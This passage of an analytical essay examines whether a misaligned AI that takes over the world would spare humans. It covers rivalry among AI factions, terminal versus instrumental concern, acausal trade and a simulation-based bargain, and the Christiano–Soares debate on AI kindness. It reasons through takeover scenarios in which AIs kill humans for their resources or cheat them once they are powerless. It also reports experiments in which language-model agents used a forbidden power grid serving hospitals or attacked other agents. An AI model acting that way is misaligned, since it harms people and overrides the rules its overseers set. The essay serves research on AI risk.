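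B will gamble on its turn, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this, so it expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it passes, 1.8 if it gambles, and 2 if it surrenders. A surrenders because it has more to lose from ruin than B does. If A valued B's victory at a millionth instead of 2, it would gamble as readily as B. In the same way, an enemy that threatened to kill humans could extort almost nothing from an AI that cared about them only a billionth as much as about everything else. Such an AI would also be unlikely to take any real risk to protect anyone.

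Carlsmith admitted that choosing locusts as the opponent was slightly unfair, since they threaten others only if someone builds them or competition produces them. One commenter put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%, so that ignoring locusts would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith had said in the talk that such confidence surprises him. He thought the best futures probably require firm limits on competition, at least against locusts, though he also found the power to impose those limits frightening.

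### When rivalry would be fatal

The sums above support Greenblatt's view that rivalry defeats a weak preference only if the AIs cannot coordinate and sparing humans sets each of them back a lot. An AI that loses a billionth of its growth each year by sparing humans can still keep up. If the setback is large but the AIs can make deals, they can all agree to wait the same month, and none of them falls behind.

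Both conditions could easily hold for a while early on, when several AIs are building industry on one planet and their factories all heat the same oceans. In the discussion of Tyre's argument, one participant was fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before the heat killed everyone, but accepted that without coordination humans might survive only in enormous shelters. An AI that devoted a millionth or a billionth of its resources to kindness might not be able to build them in an all-out race.

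Bostrom describes how such a race might end in a permanent alliance. Advanced minds might be able to inspect each other and bind themselves irrevocably to an agreement, which humans cannot do. Coalitions would then compete for members during the war, and some agents whose values put them at a disadvantage might join the winning side on terms that protected those values permanently. An AI that cared slightly about humans could make their safety a condition of joining. Bostrom considers this a wasteful and risky detour, because the winning alliance would be a singleton anyway.

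This weakens the claim that only an AI that has defeated its rivals can spare resources for humans. An AI could do so without winning if it had reached a binding settlement with its rivals or if the amount needed was small enough. The claim is strongest before a settlement, on a crowded Earth. That period might last only a few years, but the people now alive would have to survive it.

### One ruler or five factions

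Several AIs are more likely than one to include an AI that cares about humans. The comparison so far has left this out by treating several AIs as one AI under more pressure. Suppose each AI has a 30% chance of caring enough about humans to act on it. Under a single ruler, humans survive 30% of the time. With five factions whose values are independent, humans' chance of survival depends on how many of the factions have to care.

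| For humans to survive | Five independent factions | Five factions with identical values |
|---|---|---|
| at least one must care | 83% | 30% |
| at least two must care | 47% | 30% |
| at least three must care | 16% | 30% |
| all five must care | 0.2% | 30% |

The top figure is 1 − 0.7^5 and the bottom one is 0.3^5. These are illustrations, not forecasts. Five factions are much safer for humans than one ruler if one protector is enough, but humans are almost certain to die if every faction has to hold back.

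It is easier to think of ways that one careless faction could kill everyone. Any of the five could boil the oceans, release a plague or darken the sky. As Greenblatt notes, if even some of the AIs want a fast industrial expansion, it will happen unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight to stop it. One protector might be enough if it could defend a territory, or a shelter with people inside. It could also offer the other factions something in return for leaving humans alone. It might not have to offer much if they had no strong reason to harm humans, but they would have to keep the bargain. Once such bargains are binding and cover every faction, the factions are close to being a single hegemon.

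If several AI factions each cared slightly about humans, they might all wait for one another to act. Bostrom observes that when many agents want the same thing to exist and all benefit no matter who provides it, each is tempted to leave the task to someone else. A single ruler would not face this problem because it would have no one else to rely on.

It is also doubtful that the factions' values would be independent. Developers train their AIs on much the same text with similar methods, and some factions might be copies of a single model. The more alike their values, the closer all the figures for five factions come to 30%. If their values were identical, the number of factions would make no difference to whether any of them cared about humans, and having several would only add the drawbacks of rivalry.

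The table also favours the factions by giving the ruler and each faction the same 30% chance. Under the argument from security, the ruler's chance should be higher, because a ruler can act on preferences that a faction can't safely act on. If one protector is enough and the factions' values are independent, rivalry would have to cut each faction's chance from 30% to about 7% before humans had better odds under the ruler. Rivalry on a crowded Earth might reduce it that far. If all five factions must hold back, each would need a 79% chance to match the ruler's 30%.

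### Experiments on competition and scarcity

People have disagreed for centuries about what competition does to character. Adam Smith thought that markets civilise those who trade in them, while Karl Marx expected them to bring out the worst in people. Beren Millidge, who writes about AI, thinks competition can produce kindness. In one experiment, more people gave up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they were trading in a market. This is close to the question of whether rivalry overrides a weak preference about a weak creature. Later studies with other designs cast doubt on the experiment's result.

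Huber, Dreber and colleagues tried to settle the matter by having 45 research teams each design an experiment (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023). Every design had a competitive condition and a control condition. About half measured cheating, and some measured donations to charity or generosity to other participants. The organisers randomly assigned 18,123 people to the designs, about 400 to each.

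On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.022 to 0.147. If you picked one person at random from each condition, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52% of the time. The true effect varied between designs, with a standard deviation of 0.185, so we would expect competition to improve behaviour in nearly a third of such designs. Huber and colleagues found no link between a design's effect and the quality rating other teams gave it.

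This is evidence against the idea that competition quickly turns decent agents into ruthless ones, but it has less bearing on selection. In the selection argument, kind AIs are removed and the rest are copied. Nobody did this to the participants, who competed briefly for small sums. An effect too small to notice in one round of selection could still add up over a hundred.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) also put language models under pressure directly, placing four copies of the same model in a simulated building for 13 turns. Each agent used one unit of power per turn and was eliminated when it ran out. It could draw between 0.5 and 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 units from a grid. The instructions warned that the grid powered human hospitals and homes, forbade using it, and called doing so a major ethical violation. When power was scarce, all four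 agents could still survive by taking 2.5 units each from the battery. In the other conditions, they started with enough power to survive without taking any.

Mohammadi and Yavari ran 570 simulations with 11 models, all of them well behind today's best. Scarcity made nearly half of the models use the forbidden grid substantially more, but the differences between models were at least as striking. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Gemini 1.5 almost never used the grid, even when they were about to run out of power. Other models used it up to 36 times in a single simulation, even when they had all the power they needed. These results illustrate, in a toy setting, the objection that security gives an AI the means to be considerate but not a motive.

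Agents in these simulations hardly ever gave each other power, although they were copies of one model. Those that left the grid alone survived only half the time, though they could all have survived by cooperating. Having the same values did not make them good at coordinating. This is a small reason not to assume that similar AIs would easily form a bloc, although far more capable AIs might coordinate without difficulty.

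*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a harsher test, in which two agents faced each other in a world with no resources and only one could last long enough to have a chance of rescue. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials and Gemini models did so in 50%, often knowing that the attack would kill it. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared what it had in 83.3% of trials. The victims were AI agents, not humans, so the result is mostly about how AIs might treat each other when they are desperate.

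These agents were very unlike a hegemon. They had no power outside a text-based game, and may have treated it as a game. Their developers had trained them to behave well towards people and could retrain them if they didn't. An agent that left the hospital grid alone might have cared about the patients, or might only have been obeying a rule in its instructions, and nobody will be giving a hegemon instructions. The simulations also couldn't show the effect of having no rivals, because Mohammadi and Yavari varied how much power the agents had but always included four of them. To test whether freedom from rivals makes an agent kinder, researchers would have to remove its rivals without changing its resources.

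## Concern for humans as an end and as a means

An AI that treats people well while it has rivals may care about them or may only need them. An observer can't tell which until the AI has defeated its rivals and no longer needs people. In the same way, an observer can't tell an agent that cares about people from one that only obeys a rule protecting them until the rule lapses.

### A test for the difference

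*Terminal concern* means caring about humans for their own sake. An AI has it if, given two outcomes alike in everything else it values, it prefers the one in which humans survive or live well. *Instrumental concern* means treating humans well because that serves some other aim, such as finishing a factory or avoiding a revolt. The test that separates them is whether the AI would still give up something, however little, to keep humans alive if they were useless to it and no danger to it.

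The same idea fits in one line. An AI spares humans if

v + b > h + c,

where v is the value it places on them for their own sake, b is their usefulness, h is the harm they might do, and c is what it could gain by using their matter, energy and land for something else. The test sets b and h to zero, which leaves v > c. If v is zero as well, any c above zero tips the balance against humans.

Horses show what can happen to animals that people no longer need. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them. People still keep cows partly because they don't know how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful, and Soares suspects that the cow population will collapse too if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply.

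Humans are useless to the AI only if it has no use for them at all, not even as a subject of study, as goods to sell, or as a way of pleasing someone more powerful than itself. Some of those uses might remain even after the AI has no rivals left on Earth.

### What security removes

| Reason | While the AI has rivals or depends on people | Once nobody on Earth can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | Keep humans | Disappears when machines can do the work |
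| Human allies | Keep humans | Disappears |
| Humans as bargaining chips | Keep humans, if a rival cares about them | Disappears |
| Human resistance | Kill or disarm humans | Almost disappears |
| Humans building a rival AI | Kill or disarm humans | Shrinks to the expense of guarding them |
| Other uses for their matter, energy and land | Kill or displace humans | Remains |
| Terminal concern | Spare humans, if the AI can afford to | Remains |

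Unlike the other practical reasons for an AI to look after humans, its need for their labour doesn't depend on having rivals. An AI that defeated its rivals early might still need human crews to run power stations and chip factories, and it would have to look after those crews until it had enough robots, which could take years. But Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people as soon as it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that works without payment.

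The danger from humans never reaches zero, because an AI ruler has to keep watching them to remain beyond challenge. A commenter on Soares's essay proposed several superintelligent AI police officers for every living person. They would be copies of machinery the AI already used everywhere else, and they would use little energy compared with human bodies.

The remaining reason for an AI to kill humans is that it could put the resources they live on to other uses, and even a small gain could be enough. Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, provided that forests and animals contain more energy than it takes to harvest them. He is answering the common objection that the biosphere holds too little energy compared with the Sun for an AI to bother with it. He recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre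 of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning the entire living world would yield a one-time gain equal to about ten days of sunlight on Earth. That is very little for an AI about to enclose the Sun, but an AI with no terminal concern for humans has nothing to weigh against it. The AI might not burn anything, because Earth would freeze behind the solar collectors anyway. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate well before that.

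Suppose, for illustration, that humans are worth 100 to an AI as workers and allies, that removing the danger they pose is worth 40, and that using their resources for something else is worth 1. An AI with no terminal concern for humans spares them while it has rivals, because 100 is more than 40 plus 1. After it wins, their usefulness and the danger they pose both fall to zero, and it kills them because their resources are still worth 1. If humans had been worth only 20 to it, it would have killed them before winning as well. Since it kills them after winning in either case, winning can never lead this AI to spare humans it would otherwise have killed.

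Suppose the AI also has a terminal concern for humans worth 2. If humans are worth another 20 as helpers, it kills them during the struggle, because their total value of 22 is less than the 41 it gains by killing them. A secure AI with the same values no longer needs their help but spares them, because 2 is more than the 1 it would gain by killing them. The argument from security is about an AI with this kind of terminal concern. Anyone who expects an AI to have only instrumental concern has reason to hope that it needs people for as long as possible, unless something beyond Earth gives it a reason to keep them.

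### Habits, curiosity and promises

An AI that had to be considerate towards people for years might continue out of habit, which blurs the line between ends and means. A critic in the discussion of Millidge's talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, doubts that such habits would last. As a child, the critic learned to ask their parents for lifts, and stopped soon after this was no longer useful. They used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched when somebody suggested a better one. They have walked the same way for decades, but would change their gait at once in high heels. None of this takes great intelligence, so a superintelligence should find it easy to drop a courtesy that had stopped being useful.

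Evolution presumably favoured friendship because friends help each other survive, but people don't usually abandon a friend when they realise the friendship no longer benefits them. So the origin of a disposition doesn't settle whether it is an end or a means. For an AI that is considerate towards humans, that depends on whether it drops the habit or wants to keep it once it notices that it no longer gains anything by it. Whether training is likely to turn habits into ends is a separate question.

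An AI's curiosity about humans is a weaker reason for it to protect them than it seems. Another participant under *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that Soares had left out humans' scientific value to an AI. But even an AI that loves knowledge for its own sake would treat people as a source of data. It could lose interest once it had learned enough, or once it could learn the rest from brain scans. It might also need only a few thousand people, not eight billion, and have no reason to make them happy. An AI that wanted to see what humans would do if left alone would protect them for longer and interfere less, but only while it found them interesting.

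A norm of keeping bargains could fail because of who it covers. Game theorists study such norms with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to keep a bargain or break it. Say that each earns 3 if both keep it and 1 if both break it, while a player who breaks it against an honest partner earns 5 and leaves the partner with 0. In a single round, breaking it always pays better. Now let p be the chance that there will be another round. A player who always keeps the bargain can expect 3 / (1 − p) in total. One who breaks it, against a partner who never trusts them again, can expect

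5 + p / (1 − p).

Keeping the bargain is at least as good as cheating whenever p is one half or more. But this depends on the partner being able to retaliate. If humans can't stop cooperating, or if their refusal makes no difference, the hegemon gets 5 every round by cheating them and 3 by being honest, so cheating is better however long the relationship lasts.

An AI that keeps its word only to those who can punish it will stop keeping its word to humans once they can't. An AI that values keeping its word for its own sake might spare humans even when they were useless and harmless, if it had promised to. It would pass the test without caring about humans at all, because the test detects whether protection outlasts usefulness. Such protection is enough for survival, but a promise protects people only as far as its wording goes, and somebody has to obtain it before the AI is secure.

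### Millidge's case for rivals

Millidge directly challenged the argument from security in the December 2025 talk in San Diego that prompted the remarks on habits. Millidge calls a world with one ruling AI "AI monotheism" and a world with many competing AIs "AI polytheism". Most people who worry about AI polytheism expect competition to strip away everything except the drive to grow. Millidge replies that human kindness itself came out of fierce competition.

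Millidge starts with plankton, which all live on sunlight in much the same water, with almost nothing to spare. Yet no single species has replaced the rest. One reason is frequency-dependent selection. The more common a species becomes, the more its competitors gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. Competition also favours cooperation, because a group that works together can beat individuals acting alone. In Millidge's account, affection helps to hold such groups together, anger leads members to punish cheats, and envy leads them to stop anyone from becoming too powerful.

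Millidge argues that an agent freed from competition drifts. Since most ways of departing from a good design are bad, the agent tends to end up with strange traits that people wouldn't value.

Cooperative values also depend on agents having something to gain from each other, meeting repeatedly and remembering who cheated. Their ability to calculate must also be limited. People follow rules such as "thou shalt not steal" partly because they can't work out which thefts they would get away with, and an AI that could work it out might have no use for the rule. Most importantly, agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. Millidge distinguishes an AI that is more powerful than any other single agent, which a coalition can still restrain, from a hegemon, which is more powerful than all the others combined and which nothing can restrain.

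If that is right, humans should prefer that an AI have rivals, which is the opposite of what the argument from security concludes. But the conditions would hold only among the AIs. Humans would be far weaker than any of them, whether there was one AI or a thousand. One reader of the talk observed that people have learned to cooperate with others of similar power, but that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging. A second reader compared Millidge's AI societies to companies, which build reputations and honour agreements. The reader was glad that companies do this but did not care about them for their own sake, and thought a world containing only companies would be dead.

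Millidge accepts that cooperation among AIs need not involve humans. In the talk, he suggested that people might join in by connecting their brains directly to AI systems. Another reader was surprised that the plan included humans at all, and expected the interesting cooperation to begin after humans were dead.

The critic with the appointment calendar also objected that an AI that acquires more chips can fill them with copies of itself, so it may not need partners. The critic added that an ally who cooperates because it has calculated that cooperation benefits it will betray its friends as soon as that changes. The critic doesn't call that friendship, and it would count as instrumental concern under the test above.

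Millidge explains how kindness arises, while the argument from security concerns kindness that already exists, so they partly address different questions. Human history gives some support to both. People probably became kind through dealings with near equals, and some now spend money protecting whales, which can neither return the favor nor retaliate. Their concern has outlasted the conditions that produced it, and they can act on it because they are rich and safe. But people also hunted whales for centuries, so it would be unwise to count on such concern.

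Drift is the part of the challenge that could still undermine a hegemon's terminal concern for humans. In nature, traits drift because organisms copy themselves with errors and nobody corrects them. A hegemon that wants its present aims fulfilled has a reason to correct errors in its own copies, and as with succession during a race, checking one more small preference adds little work. Correction would be harder over long distances. Millidge notes that a ruling AI and a probe in a remote galaxy could exchange only a few thoughts over billions of years, which would give the probe plenty of time to develop other values. This matters much less for people on Earth, who live near the hegemon.

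His talk also suggests a more hopeful way a hegemon might form, in which AIs merge into one mind. An AI that didn't care about paperclips would have no reason to join a mind that cared about nothing else, so the merged mind would have to take on some of its members' values. In one reader's example, a mind that wants paperclips absorbs a staple-lover with 1% of the bargaining power, and the resulting mind cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. If a member with 1% of the power gave humans a thousandth of its concern, the merged mind would start with a terminal concern for humans of one part in 100,000. Such a hegemon would have formed among rivals, as Millidge prefers, and would then be free to act on the values it had inherited from them.

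The broadest reply to Millidge was that no natural force, including competition and slack, reliably produces goodness. He mostly agreed, and said he meant only that competition can produce goodness and once did.

### Selling humans to aliens

A hegemon might also keep humans alive because someone beyond Earth would reward it for doing so. Such reasons are instrumental, but they remain even after the hegemon has defeated every rival on Earth. Some people have presented such reasons directly to AI. For example, in *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) addresses mainly unfriendly AIs and promises them "several instrumental reasons" why exterminating humanity is not in their interest.

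The simplest version is that an AI might save people's brain states to sell to aliens, which Soares agreed was plausible when replying to Christiano in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. Another reader asked why aliens would want a human zoo if the AI didn't. One answer is that there may be many alien civilisations, and only one has to be interested.

An AI would keep something to sell if the chance of finding a buyer, multiplied by the price, exceeded the cost of storing it. Brain scans would take up so little room that even a very small chance of a sale might justify keeping them. But this also makes the idea a poor source of comfort, because a living population needs a habitable planet for as long as the AI is looking for buyers, perhaps millions of years, while scans need only a storage device. Unless it expected buyers to pay much more for people who had never died, the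 AI would do best to scan everyone and then use the planet for something else.

Security from rivals would help a little, because an AI struggling to survive might not take the time to scan anyone, whereas a hegemon could do so at leisure. The fate of the scans would then depend on who bought them.

### Trade without contact

*Acausal trade* is trade between parties that can never communicate or affect each other. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Explanations of it usually begin with a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. A very accurate predictor puts two boxes in front of a player. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind, and is empty otherwise. The predictor fills the boxes and leaves before the player chooses. The puzzle is whether the player should take both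 boxes or only the second.

In one variant the boxes are transparent, so the player can see the money. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, defends taking both boxes because that guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. It also grants that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, while most who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would take one box, because they think a way of making decisions should be judged by how well it serves those who use it.

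A distant civilisation could take the predictor's place. The civilisation and an AI here each control something the other wants, and each understands how the other makes decisions. If each helps only because it predicts that the other will help, both gain without ever communicating. An AI that reasoned like a two-boxer would keep everything for itself, and a civilisation that predicted this would give it nothing.

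Christiano considers arguments of this kind quite strong as reasons to give up only a tiny share of resources. Soares replied that one version, in which an agent cooperates because its choice is evidence of what similar agents elsewhere choose, had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely.

Soares helped to develop the decision theory behind acausal trade and does not reject such trade altogether, but in a 2022 essay he argued that it gives an AI no reason to be nice to the people who built it. An AI that follows his theory cooperates only with those whose behaviour depends on its own. If its opponent in a prisoner's dilemma were a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, the AI would cheat, because the rock does the same thing whatever the AI does. Humans who launch an AI without being able to tell whether it will repay them are like the rock. The AI would have a reason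 to repay them only if they had understood its thinking well enough to refuse to launch an AI that would not, and people who could do that could probably build a friendly AI instead.

This seems right about the builders. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Matolcsi calls Soares's arguments against various weaker proposals valid but says they miss the strongest one, in which humans who succeeded make the payment.

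Those humans might live in what physicists call another branch. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of reality, so there may be branches in which people with much the same history built an AI that did what they wanted. Let q be the share of branches in which humans win and honour the deal, and 1 − q the share in which the AI wins. The surviving humans spend n planets on the AI's aims wherever they win, and the AI leaves one planet, Earth, to humans wherever it wins. An AI that values all planets equally, in every branch, gains from this if

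q × n > 1 − q.

If humans win in 10% of branches, they have to offer more than nine planets. If they win in one branch in a million, they have to offer about a million, which is still a tiny share of the planets they could reach. The deal can suit both sides because many people care far more about Earth than about one more planet in a distant galaxy, while a paperclip maximiser has no preference about which planet it turns into paperclips.

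### A simulation that rewards mercy

Matolcsi prefers to describe the deal in terms of simulations. He traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007, and Christiano mentioned a version of it in 2023. If humans build an AI that shares their aims and then spread across the universe, Matolcsi wants them to use a small part of their wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations would be so convincing that an AI that had just taken over one of these societies could not tell it was in a simulation.

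The people in charge would then watch what it did. To earn the reward, it would have to stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave humans unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it could never harm them and would let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It would have to do this before it became intelligent enough to find out whether its world was real. If it complied, it would receive ten real planets. If it harmed humans or tried to test the simulation first, the people in charge would stop it, and it would receive at most a computer to run on.

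An AI that really had taken over the world would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. If s is the probability it assigns to being in one, sparing Earth gains it ten planets with probability s and loses it one planet with probability 1 − s. A paperclip maximiser should therefore spare Earth if s is more than one eleventh. It would go on to conquer the galaxy and gradually realise that nobody would bother to simulate so much, but by then it would have made itself unable to harm humans. An AI that cared mostly about its own survival would have an even stronger reason to spare Earth, because an extra planet would hardly help it survive and being switched off in a simulation would be a disaster.

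This would give a secure AI an advantage over one with rivals, much as in the argument from security. An AI in the middle of a war can't stop to guarantee everybody's safety, and might not think ten planets worth the risk of defeat. Matolcsi accepts that an AI in a hurry to seize power might kill a great many people even if it fully believed his argument.

He says there is no trick, despite his title. As in any acausal trade, humans in successful worlds give something up, in this case planets they could have filled with happy people, in exchange for the rescue of humans in unsuccessful worlds. His dispute with Soares is mostly about whether humans in successful worlds could give up enough, whether they would, and whether the AI would respond to the offer.

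### Whether the survivors could pay

Soares's main worry is that there may be hardly any survivors. An estimate that humanity has a 20% chance of success may only reflect ignorance about an outcome that is already almost fixed, so it doesn't imply that humans succeed in 20% of branches. If turning our failure into a success would take 75 independent quantum coin tosses all landing the right way, survivors would exist in one branch out of 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22. By Soares's estimate, they could not buy a single star for the losers even if they gave up everything they owned. With the four billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars used earlier, survivors would become too rare to buy one star at about 68 tosses.

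Matolcsi found it hard to believe that chance matters so little. A war over Taiwan might stop chip production, or an important researcher might fall ill. Another commenter used Soares himself as an example, arguing that quantum randomness determined which child his parents conceived. If his life's work reduces the risk of takeover by even one part in ten billion, then that chance event 35 years ago had an effect far greater than one part in 2^75.

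Soares agreed that over several decades chance could produce an entirely different set of people, some of whom might succeed, but he thought they would have a weaker motive to help us. Survivors who separated from us a few years ago would remember us and want to help, but there might be almost none of them. Those who separated long ago might be numerous, but they would hardly know us and would have an enormous number of other doomed populations to rescue. Matolcsi answered that there would also be many more of these survivors, so only the ratio of successes to failures matters.

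Matolcsi has the stronger case in this exchange, but if he is right, humans could have to give the AI a great deal in return for being spared. If humans win in one branch out of ten billion, they owe the AI about ten billion planets for each Earth it spares. That is only about one planet for every 40 billion stars within reach. However, sparing humans might also delay the AI's expansion, and Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most a hundred-millionth of everything it could reach. Compensating the AI for that loss could take up to a hundred universes if humans' odds of winning are one in ten billion, but at most about a ten-millionth of one universe if their odds are one in ten.

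Survivors could also refuse to give up the planets they had promised. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself now, while he is frightened for his family, because he suspects that a million years after a happy ending he would no longer feel like giving up ten planets. A commenter compared this to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the child ignores as an adult. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would honour a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on action figures. The commenter was not persuaded, since people in the far future might have a good use for every planet. Even if most people broke their promise, the few who kept it might own enough to carry out the plan.

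### Whether the AI would listen

Soares expects AIs in other branches to bid for the same planets too, for instance by offering paperclips in exchange for staples. Someone else pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations to reassure its younger self that it was safe to ignore humans. Matolcsi thinks running these simulations would take few resources compared with compensating the young AIs inside them. The AI would also have to compete with bids from people who value Earth at far more than one planet.

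Several commenters argued that the number of simulations shouldn't matter to an AI that reasons well, which would consider only how much each side can offer. Matolcsi largely agreed, but wanted to run many simulations anyway in case the AI that takes over is less sophisticated. This precaution is sensible because the winner might not think in terms of acausal trade. As *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out, a decision theory can recommend the best policy by its own standard without helping the agents who follow it acquire more resources. A hegemon might therefore have won its position by reasoning in quite ordinary ways. It might also refuse to give up a real planet for simulators it had never seen, as many shrewd human politicians surely would.

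Soares also argued that simulations would not sway an AI that cares about the outside world rather than its own experiences, and that a sane AI would ignore anything that amounts to a threat. Matolcsi insists that he is offering a reward. He would let even disobedient AIs keep running, and he wants every AI he creates to end up glad that it exists.

Matolcsi and Soares then tried to settle the matter with a bet, and while they worked out the terms, Matolcsi convinced Soares of two points. Soares had argued that simulators could never work out which doomed civilisations had really existed, and so would waste nearly all their resources on imaginary ones. He now accepted that they could wait until a real species in their own region of space came close to launching a dangerous AI, and make the offer to that AI. He also accepted that even if the simulators' guesses were spread very widely, AIs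 should take the deal as long as the simulations were convincing, because AIs as a group would end up controlling more than if they refused.

But Soares said that simulators who can find a real species nearby don't need a simulation. They could introduce themselves, buy the AI's makers for one star and hand over a second, instead of hiding and then giving the AI two stars for having left its makers one. He concluded that the proposal amounts to selling humans to local aliens. He conceded that a non-negligible share of those aliens might buy humans to keep their side of a bargain, but he still expected any such future to be weird rather than nice.

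Matolcsi has written that he would give ten planets to an AI that left people alone on Earth, with a deduction for everyone it killed while taking over, and two planets to an AI that killed everybody but ran their scanned minds in a virtual world. Someone else might offer more for the second outcome than the first, or want humans for a purpose that no human would choose. A hegemon with only instrumental concern for humans would treat them in whatever way earned it the most.

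## Whether a misaligned AI would care about humans at all

Trades and simulations matter most if an AI has no terminal concern for humans. The argument from security assumes that it has a little. No one has observed an AI that took over a world, so the case for this assumption rests on human minds and, more recently, those of language models.

### One clever species

Christiano made the best-known case that a misaligned AI might care about humans in 2023, in reply to an essay by Soares. By "kindness" he meant the share of its resources that an agent would use to help whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want. Soares thought the ordinary word had too many other associations and called this *pseudokindness*. Someone who wants actual cows to get what they want is kind in this sense, while someone who just likes to see pretty cows in the countryside is not.

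Christiano thinks humans collectively give more than a millionth of their resources to such things. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a millionth is about $100 million, and some individual conservation charities spend more than that. He understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth of its resources. Humans are the only clever species anyone has observed, and he found it odd to be so confident that the next type of mind would be a million times less kind.

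Humans are only one example, which is weak evidence and may also be biased. Someone who predicted that AIs would like art because humans do would be picking the trait after seeing that humans have it. Christiano replied that kindness is different because any species about to build a powerful AI, even a cruel one, would wonder whether the AI would be kind to it. Humans would therefore have asked about kindness whether or not they were kind themselves. This addresses the bias, but the evidence still comes from a single species.

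His other argument is that minds like ours contain a great many loosely related preferences, and each is another chance for a little kindness. Suppose a mind has k equally strong preferences, and each independently has a probability p of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each preference has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, a mind with a single preference has a 0.1% chance of being kind, and a mind with a thousand preferences has a 63% chance of having at least one kind preference. The average amount of kindness is the same in both cases, because one kind preference among a thousand controls only a thousandth of the mind's resources. A mind with many preferences is therefore less likely to be completely devoted to humans but much more likely to care about them slightly, which may be all they need. But if each preference has only a one-in-a-billion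 chance of being kind, even a mind with a thousand preferences has only a one-in-a-million chance of caring at all. The argument therefore can't settle how rare kindness is, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AIs would pick up stray preferences as readily as people do. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a parable about aliens with strong views on nests. In the book's supplement, they say there is a decent chance that some reader will carry forty-one stones indoors just to prove how varied human values are. They suspect that this readiness to pick up preferences is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal past.

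### Ten accidents

Yudkowsky's main reply to Christiano was that human kindness depends on many accidents of evolution and culture. He argued that people needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship. They lived mostly among allies, used empathy to understand one another, and acquired religions and a belief in objective morality. Evolution also had little time to change them after they became clever enough to do without kind instincts. Yudkowsky has given aliens he knows nothing else about perhaps a 5% chance of being nice. As Christiano understood him, he gives AIs made by machine learning almost no chance.

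Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the list. If ten unrelated things each made humans kinder, other species probably have their own accidental causes of kindness. And when many separate causes add up, most species should end up near the average. Humans would be more likely to be an outlier if their kindness had a single cause.

Whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right depends on how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose there are ten, and another kind of mind has an independent 50% chance of having each one. If any one cause is enough to produce a little kindness, about 99.9% of such minds will have some, but if all ten are necessary, only about 0.1% will. Christiano seems to have the stronger case for a faint concern of some sort, since it is hard to see why that would need every cause. Yudkowsky's list is better evidence that the concern would be unlike ours than that it would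 be absent. How it differs could affect whether it helps the humans who already exist.

A 50% chance for each cause is also more plausible for aliens, who would have evolved among relatives and rivals, than for an AI. Christiano listed different reasons that AIs might be kind. Developers train them in settings where treating people well is a good strategy and train them to imitate humans, who are known to be kind. Everyone also expects them at least to appear kind. Yudkowsky expects such training to have unintended results, as evolution did when it gave humans appetites that they now satisfy with ice cream and sex with condoms. Christiano answered that similar and apparently weaker pressures had left humans with kindness that extends well beyond the situations that produced it.

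Soares argued in *Niceness is unnatural* that the pressures that made humans kind could have different effects on a different kind of mind. People probably understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which may be why imagining someone else's pain is painful. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, and might predict humans with an unrelated part of its system. It could also be a good ally without being kind, by building a reputation for honesty, letting its partners inspect its thinking, or merging with them. These are good reasons to doubt that AIs will become kind in the way humans did, but they don't rule out AIs becoming kind in some other way.

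Soares paraphrased Christiano as starting from a 50% chance of kindness, which arguments about human peculiarities might lower to 10% but not to 0.1%. He then said the exchange had made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep and warp existing humans instead of killing them, and that the argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand. Christiano allowed that arguments about how training misfires could lower the chance of kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but said that roughly 0% "seems like a joke". Another participant became more hopeful about aliens but not about AIs. They expected AIs to act kindly and to have an accurate concept of kindness, without valuing it.

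### Nature reserves and factory farms

Christiano's estimate of a millionth comes largely from how humans treat weaker creatures, but humans also run factory farms and, as one critic pointed out, spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs than on protecting animals. An AI with a weak preference in favour of humans might likewise have a much stronger one that led it to harm them.

A weak preference changes a choice only when little else is at stake. Suppose a shopper values a hen's comfort at 1 and cheap eggs at 50. The shopper won't give up cheap eggs to make the hen comfortable, but will pay more for eggs from a hen in a better cage if the extra money is worth only 0.5 to them.

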